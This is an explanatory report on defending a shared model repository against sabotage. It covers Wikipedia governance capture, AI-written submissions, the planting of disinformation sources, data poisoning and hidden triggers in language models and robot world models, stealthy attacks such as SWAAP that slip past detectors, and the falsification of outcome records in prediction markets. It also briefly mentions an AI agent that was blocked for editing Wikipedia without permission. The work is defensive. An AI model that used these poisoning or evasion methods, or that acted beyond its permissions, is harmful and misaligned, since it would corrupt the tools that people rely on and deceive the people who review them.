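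From at least 2011 to 2020, a small group of administrators in charge of review on Croatian Wikipedia introduced far-right bias and disinformation, and reverted or blocked editors who objected. From 2017 to 2020, the site's article on the Jasenovac concentration camp called it a "collection and labor camp". *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) uses interviews with 15 people to examine why Serbian Wikipedia, which is similar in size and age, largely avoided the same problem.

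They point to who controlled appointments. Bureaucrats appoint and remove administrators, and for a time one member of the group was practically the only active bureaucrat on Croatian Wikipedia. Another member installed friendly administrators and two checkusers, one of whom later fabricated account data to support a claim of innocence, according to a volunteer who handles cases across Wikipedia. The group made its decisions in private chats. Serbian Wikipedia's founder had instead offered administrator rights to anyone who stayed a month and bureaucrat rights after two, which produced a larger and more varied leadership.

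The Croatian group controlled page protection, blocks and checkuser searches, so all three gave it more power. Outsiders eventually broke its hold. *Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021) reports that the wider Wikimedia community banned the leading administrator, who had also used false accounts, from every project in November 2020. The Serbian approach has a different weakness, because an impostor as patient as Jia Tan would have had full control within two months. A repository can spread its powers widely if no single holder can use them alone and people outside the subject can remove a reviewer.

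Undisclosed paid editing can also get past review, because a reviewer sees only the text and its sources, and a competent paid article looks much like a volunteer's. Wikimedia's terms require paid editors to disclose who pays them. In 2015, English Wikipedia blocked 381 accounts in the Orangemoody case, whose operators charged businesses to publish and protect articles about them. Checkusers could link the accounts to one another once somebody became suspicious. They would have less evidence if a road contractor paid one real hydrologist to publish the 11% figure.

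### AI-written submissions

By 2024, reviewers also faced text that took almost no effort to produce. A paper covered in The Signpost (2024) found significant AI-generated content in 4.36% of 2,909 articles created on English Wikipedia that August, using detectors set to wrongly flag no more than 1% of older articles. Wiki Education, which supports students and experts who write for Wikipedia, ran a detector on 3,078 new articles from its programmes, and it flagged 178. About half the organisation's staff then spent a month in the summer of 2025 reviewing the flagged articles, according to its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*. The share of articles flagged fell after Wiki Education began intervening, as it reports in *Generative AI and Wikipedia*.

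English Wikipedia changed its rules three times in eight months. In August 2025, administrators gained the power to delete obviously unchecked AI articles without the usual week-long discussion. One sign they look for is a chatbot's reply to its user left in the text, according to heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*. Under a guideline added in November, editors should not use AI to generate new articles from scratch. A stronger guideline in March 2026 also barred AI-generated content from existing articles, though editors may still use AI to polish their own writing, according to Adair (2026) in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. Wikipedia has also blocked an AI agent called TomWikiAssist for editing without permission, InternetUA (2026) reports.

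A repository that expects AI agents to contribute can't copy the ban, but it could adapt the procedure described on Wikipedia's page on presumptive removal. If an editor has a history of AI use and meets certain other conditions, volunteers may revert that person's edits without reviewing each one. Anyone may restore an edit but must check it against its sources, so the work of checking moves from the patrollers to whoever wants to keep the material. This rule would suit a repository that receives a hundred generated flood models from one careless account. Reviewers would first have to establish that the account was careless, because an attacker could otherwise use the rule against an honest rival by making a false accusation.

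### Planting the sources

Checking a claim against its source works only if the source is reliable. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Few people read the sites, and researchers suspect their main audience is software. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found links to them in Wikipedia articles and chatbot answers. Riddle reports that Viginum, a French agency that monitors foreign interference, documented the systematic insertion of such links into Wikipedia.

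In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, put 15 false stories from the network to ten chatbots and reported that 33% of answers repeated them. A second audit the following month, described in *LLMs grooming or data voids*, found that only 5% of 416 answers from four chatbots supported a false claim, while 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with a caution. Almost all the citations came from questions about obscure details that mainstream outlets hadn't covered. The paper therefore attributes the problem to "data voids", subjects with few good sources, and finds little evidence that the network had manipulated the chatbots. It also criticises NewsGuard for publishing neither its full questions nor its scoring rules, and for counting some answers that had identified a claim as disinformation.

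The lower figure is more transparent, but it comes from repeating just 13 questions, and developers have since replaced the chatbots in both audits. The two explanations are compatible. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes earlier research suggesting that hostile states may target data voids on purpose, and Lawfare makes a similar argument.

Most small rivers are data voids. If the only report on a river's floods is one that the road contractor commissioned and posted online, both an AI agent searching for evidence and a conscientious reviewer will find that report. Commissioning a second, independent estimate fills the gap, whether or not anyone meant to exploit it.

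### Checking a coefficient takes longer than checking a sentence

A reviewer can check whether a river flooded in 1998 by reading a newspaper, but checking a flood probability of 12% requires the gauge records, the statistical method and enough training to rerun the analysis. BioModels, the repository of biological models, has measured how much work such checks take.

In *Reproducibility in systems biology modelling* (2021), Tiwari, Kananathan and colleagues tried to recreate at least one main figure from the paper for each of 455 published models, using different software from the original.

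| Result | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Worked from the published description | 233 | 51% |
| Worked after curators corrected errors | 40 | 9% |
| Worked after the authors helped | 13 | 3% |
| Never worked | 169 | 37% |

The curators spent an average of about a week on each model. They wrote to the original authors about 90 models and got replies about 27. The errors they could fix included a minus sign in place of a plus, a parameter of 0.01 that should have been 0.001, and nanomoles written as micromoles. They couldn't tell what was wrong with 70 of the models that never worked. The sample wasn't random, but Tiwari and colleagues think it understates the problem, because curators were less likely to select models that seemed broken at first glance.

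Errors like these make sabotage harder to recognize. Suppose one submission in 1,000 is sabotage and every sabotaged model fails the first time someone tries to reproduce it. If 49% of honest models fail too, a failure raises the chance of sabotage from 0.1% to only 0.2%. A saboteur who misplaces a decimal point, causing a flood barrier to be canceled, can call it a typing mistake and will usually be believed.

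A careful saboteur who writes both the description and the code can make them agree. A model with a false value of 11% would then reproduce its own figures and pass BioModels' check, which was not designed to catch this.

Reviewers can check whether a contributor's errors all point the same way. Honest mistakes should favour building the barrier about as often as they count against it, so six independent mistakes would all count against it by chance about 1.6% of the time. But among 1,000 honest contributors with six mistakes each, about 16 would have such a record, so it justifies a closer look at the contributor's other models but not an accusation.

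### A review procedure for a submitted model

If a full check takes a week per model, 1,000 submissions a year would occupy about 20 full-time reviewers. One reviewer would be enough if only one submission in twenty needed a full check, so the procedure has to identify the submissions that could change a decision.

1. Run the model automatically from its listed inputs, and repeat the run in a second simulation engine where one exists. Return a model that fails to its contributor with the error, and don't speculate about motives.

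2. Put the new version and the last reviewed one through the costs and values of every town that has registered them. Count the recommendations that change.

3. Hold the submission for approval if it reverses any recommendation, uses up more than half of any town's decision margin, or changes stated values in a model that others import. For the flood barrier, half the margin is 80,000, which corresponds to a drop in probability of about 0.44 points. The repository would therefore hold a change from 12% to 11.5% as well as one to 11%. It can publish everything else at once, marked as unreviewed.

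4. Open the source behind each changed number in a held submission and confirm that it contains or supports that number. Look for a second source with no connection to the contributor.

5. Have a qualified reviewer rebuild the number from the data, and a second one approve the result. The repository should choose both at random from people with no stake in the decision, and publish their reasons. If it can't find anyone qualified, the change should stay on hold, with a public note explaining why.

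6. Tell the affected towns that a change is waiting and what it would do to their decisions. They keep the old version by default, but an honest correction may be urgent, and a town about to sign a contract may prefer to wait for the result. Set a deadline for the review, and send appeals to people who work on other subjects.

7. Check a random 5% of the submissions that went straight through. Someone who slips in 20 small distortions then has a 64% chance that a reviewer will examine at least one of them. Someone who needs only one has a 5% chance, so the rules for holding submissions have to catch any single edit that could change a decision.

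## Screening data and learned models for poisoning

A reviewer can trace a figure in a written flood model, such as 12%, back to the report it came from. A learned flood simulator contains no such figure, so the reviewer has to look for tampering in the training data or in how the finished model behaves.

### How false records change a model

Training software gives the model a past situation, compares its prediction with the recorded outcome, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times over all the records. A false record pushes the parameters the wrong way, and the harm depends on whether true records push them back. One false "no flood" has little effect among hundreds of true records of heavy rain on wet ground, but if it is the only record of those conditions, the model has nothing else to learn from.

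An attacker who scatters false records through the data causes a general loss of quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on text with a known share of corrupted material and compared them with clean twins. The relative rise in prediction error, Δ, roughly followed a power law,

Δ ≈ C × εᵃ,

where ε is the corrupted share, and C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. Under standard smoothness assumptions a would be 2, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the harm. The measured exponents were not whole numbers and drifted during training, so an operator can't work out the damage in advance. But an ordinary accuracy test will reveal this kind of poisoning once it does much harm.

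A targeted error, such as a drop from 12% to 11% for one river, is harder to detect because it barely affects overall accuracy. An attacker can cause one by adding false records or, as in the radon survey, by deleting true ones.

A hidden trigger, or backdoor, makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a particular pattern. A flood simulator with a backdoor could forecast well for years, then predict no flooding whenever the rainfall file contained a certain sequence of readings. Accuracy tests would miss the backdoor unless the test data included that sequence.

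### 250 documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a hidden trigger in a language model. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on text that included 100, 250 or 500 documents teaching the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. The trigger failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The models wrote normally when the phrase was absent.

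Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. If success had depended on the percentage, an attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents to poison the largest model. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

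This is probably because clean text never contains the trigger phrase, so adding more of it doesn't correct what the model learned from the poisoned text. In a pooled flood estimate, by contrast, every honest study pulls the average back, so an attacker needed two false estimates against five honest ones but eight against twenty-five. Growing a repository a hundredfold therefore makes its averages harder to move but may not protect it any better against triggers.

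The figure of 250 does not hold in every case. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to plant a hidden tool call in a 4-billion-parameter model. No trigger worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, however little clean data there was, and success was common only from about 1,000. Clean data helped the attacker, because without enough of it the model also misbehaved when the trigger was absent, which made the poisoning easy to detect.

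Souly and colleagues did not test whether their trigger would survive the further training that turns a raw language model into a product. Extra clean training did weaken another trigger, which switched the model's language. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, gave poisoned models a full course of clean training to turn them into agents that run computer commands. With 0.1% of the original training text poisoned and an ordinary-looking file path as the trigger, the largest agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. A rare string of symbols worked on only 10.5% of prompts in the largest agent, and on 1.4% in a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents.

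Planted opinions faded more. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented comments that favoured one company over a rival. In the largest model, the poison raised the preference for that company by 19 points, which fell to 2.6 points after clean instruction training. They also estimated that an attempt to plant text in a web page's comments has about a 0.13% chance of reaching a training set, because many pages take no comments and filters discard most of the rest. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents in. If a repository accepts most of what it receives, the attacker would need to submit only a few more than 250.

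Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to choose the poison before the defender inspects the data and the model. This is true of a dataset collected once, but a repository accepts contributions all the time, so an attacker can see what gets through and try again.

### SWAAP: false dynamics close to the true ones

The most direct evidence on learned world models comes from simulated robots. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) describes an attack on robots that plan by predicting the results of 512 candidate action sequences, three steps ahead, and then starting on the best one. The robot's owner updates its world model with 5,000 new transitions, each a record of a state, an action and the state that followed. The attacker can alter the recorded next state in up to 10% of them.

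The attack, SWAAP, first searches for false dynamics that are close to the true ones but would make the robot plan badly. It then alters the chosen transitions so that ordinary fine-tuning moves the model towards those dynamics, keeping each alteration about as large as the model's normal prediction error. The alterations still shift the model because they push it in the same direction, whereas normal errors point in many directions and largely cancel out.

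The table shows average scores on five of the twelve tasks in the main experiment, where higher is better. The last column shows the effect of altering the same number of records without first searching for harmful dynamics.

| Task | Clean | SWAAP | Random alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog-run | 637 | 478 | 607 |
| soccer | 1,724 | 1,479 | 1,711 |
| humanoid-walk | 868 | 775 | 826 |
| push | 1,784 | 1,641 | 1,476 |
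| cheetah-run | 838 | 806 | 830 |

The attack cut scores by a quarter on dog-run and 11% on humanoid-walk, but by only 4% on cheetah-run. On the push task, random alterations did more harm than the attack.

The poisoned data looked almost normal. One detector tested on it reads each sequence of transitions in order, adds up how far the outcomes stray from a clean model's predictions, and raises an alarm if the total gets too high. Its AUC is the chance that it scores a poisoned sequence higher than a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the push task, the AUC was 0.864 for a cruder version of the attack but 0.509 for the stealthy one. With false alarms on 6% of clean sequences, the detector caught 40% of the crude poison and 8% of the stealthy poison.

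The finished models were easier to tell apart. The gap between predicted and actual states rose from 5.2% to 6.4% on dog-run and doubled on the push task. An operator could notice this by comparing predictions with outcomes, but only after someone has used the model.

These experiments assume an attacker who can write to the training data and knows the model's design, parameters and training method. If a repository publishes its models, anyone may know all three. In a preliminary test where the attacker didn't know the victim model's parameters, the soccer score fell from 1,380 to 1,115 and the push score from 1,290 to 1,064, but these drops were smaller than the variation in scores between episodes.

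More clean data also helped. In a less cautious version of the attack, the humanoid-walk score fell to 521 when 500 of 5,000 transitions were false. With 500 false transitions among 25,000, the score was 679, well below the clean score of 866. Checking that consecutive records match helped less. In a continuous recording, each state appears as the outcome of one step and the start of the next, so altering only one copy leaves a mismatch. A version of the attack that altered both copies in 5% of the transitions still lowered the score to 784, though its data differed slightly more from normal data.

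A road contractor would want an attack that steers planning towards a chosen action, but SWAAP only makes planning worse in general. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (2026) comes closer to such an attack. In its experiments, recordings that look safe become harmful when a world model uses them to generate training data, and a robot trained on that data acquires a hidden trigger. Someone who inspected only the original recordings would approve them.

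### Filtering out odd records

An outlier filter removes records that look unlike the rest, so it depends on poison looking unusual, which it sometimes does. In *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026), a filter that grouped similar recordings removed over 98% of the poison in most tests and never more than 8% of the clean data. But in one test where it removed 99% of the poison, 54 poisoned recordings remained, and a few dozen were enough to make the attack succeed far more often.

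If an attack needs 250 documents and a filter catches 98%, the attacker has to submit 12,500. The filter helps a repository that limits submissions. With a cap of ten per account, the attacker would need 1,250 accounts instead of 25. Without a cap, an attacker with an AI writing tool can produce the additional documents with very little extra effort.

Filters are least effective against poisoned data made to look normal. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) finds standard anomaly detectors largely ineffective against such data. *TraceGuard* (2026) attributes part of the problem to filters that judge each sample separately, when the damage comes from many samples acting together. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), poisoning could survive filtering even by defenders who had been told the exact method and target.

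An outlier filter may also remove the records a flood simulator needs most. Serious floods are rare and extreme, so a filter that discards the most unusual 1% of river readings may discard most of them.

### Why trimming backfired

Trimmed training ranks records by how badly they fit a model's predictions, discards the worst, trains on the rest and repeats. It assumes that the poisoned records fit worst. Hu, Sun and Zheng tested a version that discards 20% of the records against the less cautious SWAAP attack on humanoid-walk. The score fell from 521 without trimming to 183 with it.

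They suspect that the attack causes trimming to discard clean records. SWAAP keeps its false records about as close to the model's predictions as ordinary ones, so the records that fit worst may be genuine but unusual movements. If all 1,000 discarded records were clean, the poisoned share would rise from 10% (500 of 5,000) to 12.5% (500 of 4,000). That alone is unlikely to explain the drop, because in another test the robot still scored 317 with 20% of its records poisoned and no trimming. Trimming probably removed clean records that would have corrected the false dynamics. But this was one task, and scores varied widely between episodes.

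A flood simulator could go wrong in the same way. It predicts extreme floods least accurately, so trimming would remove the records of those floods and keep a subtly altered record of an ordinary wet week.

### Trusted data and influence checks

A repository can hold back a set of records it has verified and check new data or a new model's forecasts against them. This assumes that the set is clean and covers the conditions that matter. *SAGE* (2026) lists published defences that need anything from 100 verified examples to 20% of the training data. The detection score of one of them, De-Pois, fell from roughly 0.9 with a trusted share of 20% to about 0.7 as the share approached 0.5%.

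Choosing the trusted set automatically is risky. *SAGE* cites an image study that tried five criteria for picking out clean data. None was precise enough, and several did worse than random selection against at least one attack. A repository therefore has to verify the trusted data some other way, perhaps by running a few gauges of its own. It should also keep confirmed poison from past incidents, which most defences of this kind discard. Even a perfectly clean trusted set won't expose a hidden trigger, because it won't contain the trigger.

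An auditor can also use influence scores, as with the gauge records, to find the training records that most lower the flood probability for one river, and then look up who supplied them. This suits targeted errors, but the auditor has to know which output to examine, and doesn't when the model has a hidden trigger. The auditor should also add up the scores by contributor, sensor and upload date to catch records that matter only as a group.

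### Searching for a trigger

A trigger search examines the finished model, so it can work when the training data is private or lost. The US intelligence research agency IARPA spent several years testing such methods. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when clean models are available for comparison, but it is much less effective on large ones. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to find an input that sets off the bad behaviour. It was arguably the most successful approach in IARPA's tests, but it takes far more computation.

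Weight analysis has improved since then. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a scan that needs neither data nor a collection of known poisoned models. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. However, both language models in the test were small, and an attacker who knows about the scan can train a model to produce misleading scan results.

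Some methods look for a backdoor's trigger by letting the model generate text freely, in case the trigger appears in the output. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on one backdoor and found that only one of 512 samples was related to it, and that sample would not have activated it.

Finding a trigger doesn't prove that someone planted it. IARPA's teams found that models also develop "natural" triggers by learning false shortcuts, such as linking cows with grass. The teams could not reliably remove a trigger without harming the model, so a repository that finds one should withdraw the model until someone can retrain it. Methods that worked on image models often failed on language models, so scanners built for chatbots may not work on a flood simulator.

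### Bounds that hold whatever the attacker writes

A certified bound is a mathematical guarantee that poison up to a given amount could not have changed the result, whatever the poison looks like.

Suppose 500 volunteers supply the records for a flood simulator. The repository assigns the volunteers at random to 50 groups, trains a separate simulator on each group's records, and has the simulators vote on whether the town should build a flood barrier. Each volunteer can then affect only one vote. If the vote is 38 to 12 for building and 12 volunteers cheated, honest data would still have produced a majority of at least 26 to 24. With 13 cheaters, honest data could have produced a tie. In general, cheaters cannot have changed the result if their number is less than half the winning lead.

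This guarantee has three limits. One person with 13 accounts could defeat it. Each simulator learns from only ten volunteers, so it will probably forecast less well than one trained on all the data. Close decisions get almost no protection, because a vote of 27 to 23 is safe against only one cheat. The vote on the barrier could easily be that close, since the barrier's margin is 8% of its price.

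Published bounds for learned decision-making are also small. *COPA* (2022) certified software that learned to play video games from recorded play. At best, the software tolerated poison in 0.02% of the recordings for one game and 0.01% for another, or roughly 20 recordings out of more than 100,000 in each case. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates two guarantees that a town might want. One sets a minimum for the average reward, which for the town would be the money saved over many decisions. The other guarantees, with a stated probability, that poison has not changed the action in a particular situation.

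### What to run on every submission

A repository can run checks on every submission if they don't require retraining. It can cap the number of records from each new account, compare the records with the current model's predictions, and score each submitted model on the trusted set. For small language models, it can also scan the weights. These checks should catch crude poisoning and many honest mistakes.

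A flagged submission should get another quick check before a full review. Suppose 10 of 1,000 submissions are poisoned and the detector from the push task performs as well on submissions as it did on sequences. It would flag about 59 clean submissions, plus four of the poisoned ones if the poisoning was crude, or about one if it was stealthy. At a week per full review, the false alarms alone would occupy one reviewer for more than a year.

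The costlier checks belong on models that many towns import or that feed close decisions:

- **Retraining without each major contributor.** If 20 organisations supply most of the data, this takes 20 training runs and shows whether any one of them could have reversed a recommendation.
- **Trigger inversion**, for models that arrive already trained from outside.
- **A trial attack.** SWAAP took one to two hours to find its harmful dynamics and about ten minutes to alter the data, on a single desktop computer. Operators can run a similar attack on their own copy to see how much damage a 10% share of false records could do.
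- **A certified vote**, with the bound published next to the recommendation.

If the vote on the barrier is 27 to 23, the operators should tell the town that two dishonest volunteers could have decided it. The town can then pay for an independent gauge or a second estimate before it commits 2.0 million.

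## Protecting the outcome records that models are scored on

A poisoned model can pass every check on its data and parameters, so a repository's operators may discover the problem only when the model's predictions stop matching outcomes. That comparison is a defence only if the outcome record is correct. If someone falsifies the record, accurate models score badly and the repository may rank the poisoned model above them.

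A few false entries in the outcome records can make a less accurate model outscore a more accurate one. Suppose 500 towns each have a 12% chance of a serious flood, and 60 of them flood. A model that predicts 12% gets a slightly better Brier score than one that predicts 11%. The two would tie at 57.5 floods, halfway between their predictions of 60 and 55. If local officials record three of the 60 serious floods as minor, the count drops to 57 and the 11% model scores better. Chance alone moves the count by seven or more over a third of the time, so nobody could tell from the total that three floods were missing. A model that predicts 7% would beat the 12% model only if officials hid at least 13 floods.

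### Pushing the price that settles a bet

The best evidence on what people will do to change a record comes from a bet on the price of Bitcoin. Polymarket's five-minute contract pays $1 if Bitcoin ends a five-minute round at or above its starting price, and nothing otherwise. Rounds run continuously. Until August 2026, the result depended on one price reading at the start of the round and one at the end. Both came from Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges.

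Someone who holds "up" shares can try to change the result by buying Bitcoin in the last few seconds. This person is trying to change the outcome that the prediction market is about, rather than the market's own price. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, first posted in June 2026 and revised in November) examined whether traders were doing this.

The Bitcoin market is much larger than the contract. In a typical round, people traded about 105,000 shares on Polymarket and $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance, the largest exchange. But a manipulator only has to nudge Bitcoin across its starting price at the end of the round. Suppose a group holds 8,800 "up" shares that cost 50 cents each, and Bitcoin is just below its starting price. The group buys $1.7 million of Bitcoin, the price ends above where it started, and the group makes $4,400 on the shares. If it then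 sells the Bitcoin for 0.02% less than it paid, it loses $340 plus fees. The shareholding and the Bitcoin purchase are close to the study's averages for suspicious rounds with an upward push. The 50-cent share price and the 0.02% loss are assumptions.

Dai, Jia and Yu also built a mathematical model of the two markets. In the model, the pushes hurt people who never trade with the manipulator. Bitcoin dealers learn that a late purchase may carry no information, so they raise their prices less after any late purchase, including honest ones that would have brought the price back to the line. In the worked example, an ordinary buyer pays 50 cents for a contract that pays out only 47% of the time. Everyone who uses the closing price also gets a less reliable guide to what Bitcoin is worth.

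### What changed when the contract launched

The contract's launch on 12 February 2026 provided a natural experiment. Dai, Jia and Yu divided each five-minute period on Binance into 30 ten-second slices and measured the gap between buying and selling in each. In the summer and early autumn of 2025, before Polymarket offered any of these short Bitcoin contracts, the last slice looked like most of the others. After the five-minute contract launched, the gap in the last slice was about 50% larger relative to the rest of the period, and the price moved 15% more.

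About a tenth of that last price move reversed within the next ten seconds, whereas before the launch there was no reversal. If traders had been reacting to news, the price should have stayed at its new level. The pattern was strongest in the rounds where a push was most likely to matter, the roughly 6% in which the contract's price was still between 40 and 60 cents ten seconds before the end. In those rounds, the late burst of trading was 3.9 times as large as in the others, and about a quarter of the price move reversed.

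The researchers looked for suspicious rounds by dividing the gap between buying and selling in each round's last slice by the median gap in its first 25 slices. A round with a median gap of $20,000 and a last gap of $1 million would score 50. They labelled the top tenth as manipulated, a total of 1,613 rounds with scores above 16. The score doesn't use the contract's price or its result. The labelled rounds were more common overnight and at weekends, when it takes less money to move Bitcoin's price.

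When one side's market-implied chance of winning was at least 90% with ten seconds left, that side lost only 1% of ordinary rounds, but 34% of manipulated rounds in which the late trading went against it.

That comparison alone doesn't prove manipulation, because sudden bad news would also cause heavy selling and turn a likely "up" into a "down". Sorting rounds by the direction of late trading selects those rounds too. The comparison does show that late trades big enough to overturn a near-certain result were fairly common, with about 300 attempts in two months. The price reversals and the concentration in close rounds are better evidence of why people made these trades.

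### Who profited

Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain, so the researchers could calculate each account's profits. They classed an account as a manipulator if it took part in at least five manipulated rounds and made at least $2,000 from them in total. Of about 243,000 accounts, 821 met both criteria. These accounts gained $8.2 million in manipulated rounds over two months and roughly broke even in the rest. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the manipulated rounds, and professional market makers, who offer to buy and sell throughout, lost $0.6 million.

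These labels are based on profits, and nobody observed what the traders intended. Any rule that selects winners will find a profitable group, and traders who were just lucky in those rounds would also tend to break even elsewhere. The 821 wallets probably include some lucky or well-informed traders, and may leave out manipulators who lost money.

The main innocent explanation is hedging. A market maker who has sold many "up" shares loses money if Bitcoin rises, and can offset the risk by buying Bitcoin. Those purchases could unintentionally push the price over the line. Dai, Jia and Yu reply that the market makers' exposure built up steadily during a round, while the Bitcoin trading came almost entirely at the end. There is also little to hedge when one side is already at 90%, because a small move in Bitcoin then barely changes the value of the shares.

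A market maker who waited until the last moment to hedge would not need to buy $1.7 million of Bitcoin. In rounds with an upward push, market makers as a group were short by about 1,350 shares, so they could lose at most about $1,400.

### Settling on an average

Polymarket announced a new rule a month after the study first appeared. From 14 August, the five-minute contract used the average price over 60 seconds instead of a single reading. A push that raises the price by 0.06% for the last ten seconds now raises the settlement price by 0.01%.

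The table shows how often the favourite lost before and after the change. "Pushed" rounds are those with unusually heavy late trading against the favourite.

| Market's confidence in the favourite | Ordinary, Feb–Apr | Pushed, Feb–Apr | Ordinary, Aug–Oct | Pushed, Aug–Oct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 41% | 65% | 46% | 24% |
| 60–70% | 29% | 68% | 33% | 16% |
| 70–80% | 18% | 54% | 24% | 23% |
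| 80–90% | 9% | 54% | 13% | 12% |
| 90–100% | 1% | 34% | 2% | 3% |

After the change, heavy late trading no longer helped the side it favoured, and the extra late trading in close rounds disappeared. In the 79 days before the change, the 921 wallets identified by the researchers' rule made $7.4 million in manipulated rounds. Over 79 days afterwards, the same wallets made $8,000 in such rounds.

Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because lucky traders rarely stay lucky. The researchers got a rough idea of how much luck could contribute by applying a similar rule to the period after the change, this time looking for heavy one-sided trading over the whole last minute. The rule found 184 wallets with $1.1 million in profits, and those wallets did just as well in ordinary rounds. Luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain $7.4 million.

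Manipulators could have adapted by spreading their purchases over the full minute, but the study found little sign of this in the first eleven weeks. Favourites did lose more often when trading over the last minute went heavily against them, but news could also explain this.

A longer contract was safer even without averaging. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract also settled on single readings, but trading rose by only about 7% near its closes, with no detectable effect on the price. Bitcoin typically moves about 0.06% in five minutes and 0.11% in fifteen, so the price is less often close enough to the longer contract's settlement threshold for a small push to change the outcome.

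### Falsified and disputed records

Traders in the Bitcoin contract changed a real price, but people can also tamper with the source that reports an outcome. In November 2025, Polymarket users had put $1.3 million into a contract on whether Russia would take the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad. The result depended on a map from the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank. According to 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting*, the map showed a false Russian advance on 15 November, the contract paid out, and the advance then disappeared from the map.

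The Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) confirmed an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" and apologised, without mentioning betting. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reports that the institute then removed a researcher's name from its maps and website, and cites a source who said the researcher had been fired. The institute didn't confirm this, and the article doesn't identify any bet by the researcher.

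The contract's terms made a small edit to the map valuable. A similar contract listed by Struct counted an intersection as captured if the map showed any part of it in red by the deadline, even if control was later lost. Another contract, on the whole town, named a second map to use if the first became unavailable, according to Struct. Such a backup does not protect against a false edit to a map that is still online.

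In March 2025, Polymarket ran a $7 million market on whether President Trump would secure a minerals agreement with Ukraine by the end of the month. It settled the market as "yes" on 25 March although nobody had confirmed a deal, according to CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market*. Holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote on such disputes, and those with more tokens get more votes. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* reports that one large holder cast enough votes to sway the result. Polymarket acknowledged that the outcome went against users' expectations but refused refunds.

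The 2026 case involves a thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport that Polymarket used to settle bets on Paris's daily high temperature. Readings jumped by 4°C on the evening of 6 April and by 5°C on 15 April, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). Euronews (2026) reports that the first jump took twelve minutes and did not appear in other sources. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that one user won $21,398 on the second jump and that meteorologists concluded the rise could not have been natural.

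Météo-France, the French national weather agency, filed a police complaint about tampering. It told DL News that it had found physical evidence on an instrument and odd readings. Police opened an investigation, and Polymarket stopped relying on that sensor, according to Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). A popular story that someone used a hair dryer remains unverified.

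The airport needs those readings to operate safely, and an accurate weather model scored against them would have received a worse score on both days. Bets can therefore harm a repository's operator even when the operator has no involvement in them. By mid-November 2025, Polymarket had nearly 100 active contracts on the war in Ukraine, with almost $100 million at stake, according to Meduza (2025). The Institute for the Study of War says it never agreed to the use of its maps to settle these contracts.

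### Choosing outcomes that are hard to move

Before a repository scores models on an outcome, it should estimate what a contributor would have to spend to change that outcome or its record. Raising a river's level would take a lot of money, but a contributor could tamper with a single gauge cheaply, and might need only a phone call to persuade an official to classify a flood as "minor". A repository should also not score a crop model on yields reported by the farm that contributed the model. If there is no independent source of yields, it should publish the model as unscored.

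Yes-or-no outcomes are especially vulnerable, because a tiny change near the threshold reverses the result. Suppose a flood counts as serious if water enters at least 50 homes. An official who reports 49 homes instead of 51 changes the record from a serious flood to a minor one. If models predict the number of flooded homes, the same lie changes the recorded outcome by only 4%.

For some outcomes, averaging over time limits the effect of a brief false reading. Even if the Paris thermometer had read 4°C too high for a full twelve minutes, the daily average would have risen by only 0.03°C. But a flood does its damage at the peak, which a daily average would hide. For floods, the repository can instead take the median of several gauges. If three gauges read 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2 metres and someone raises the last reading to 5.0, the average rises from 3.1 to 3.7 but the median stays at 3.1.

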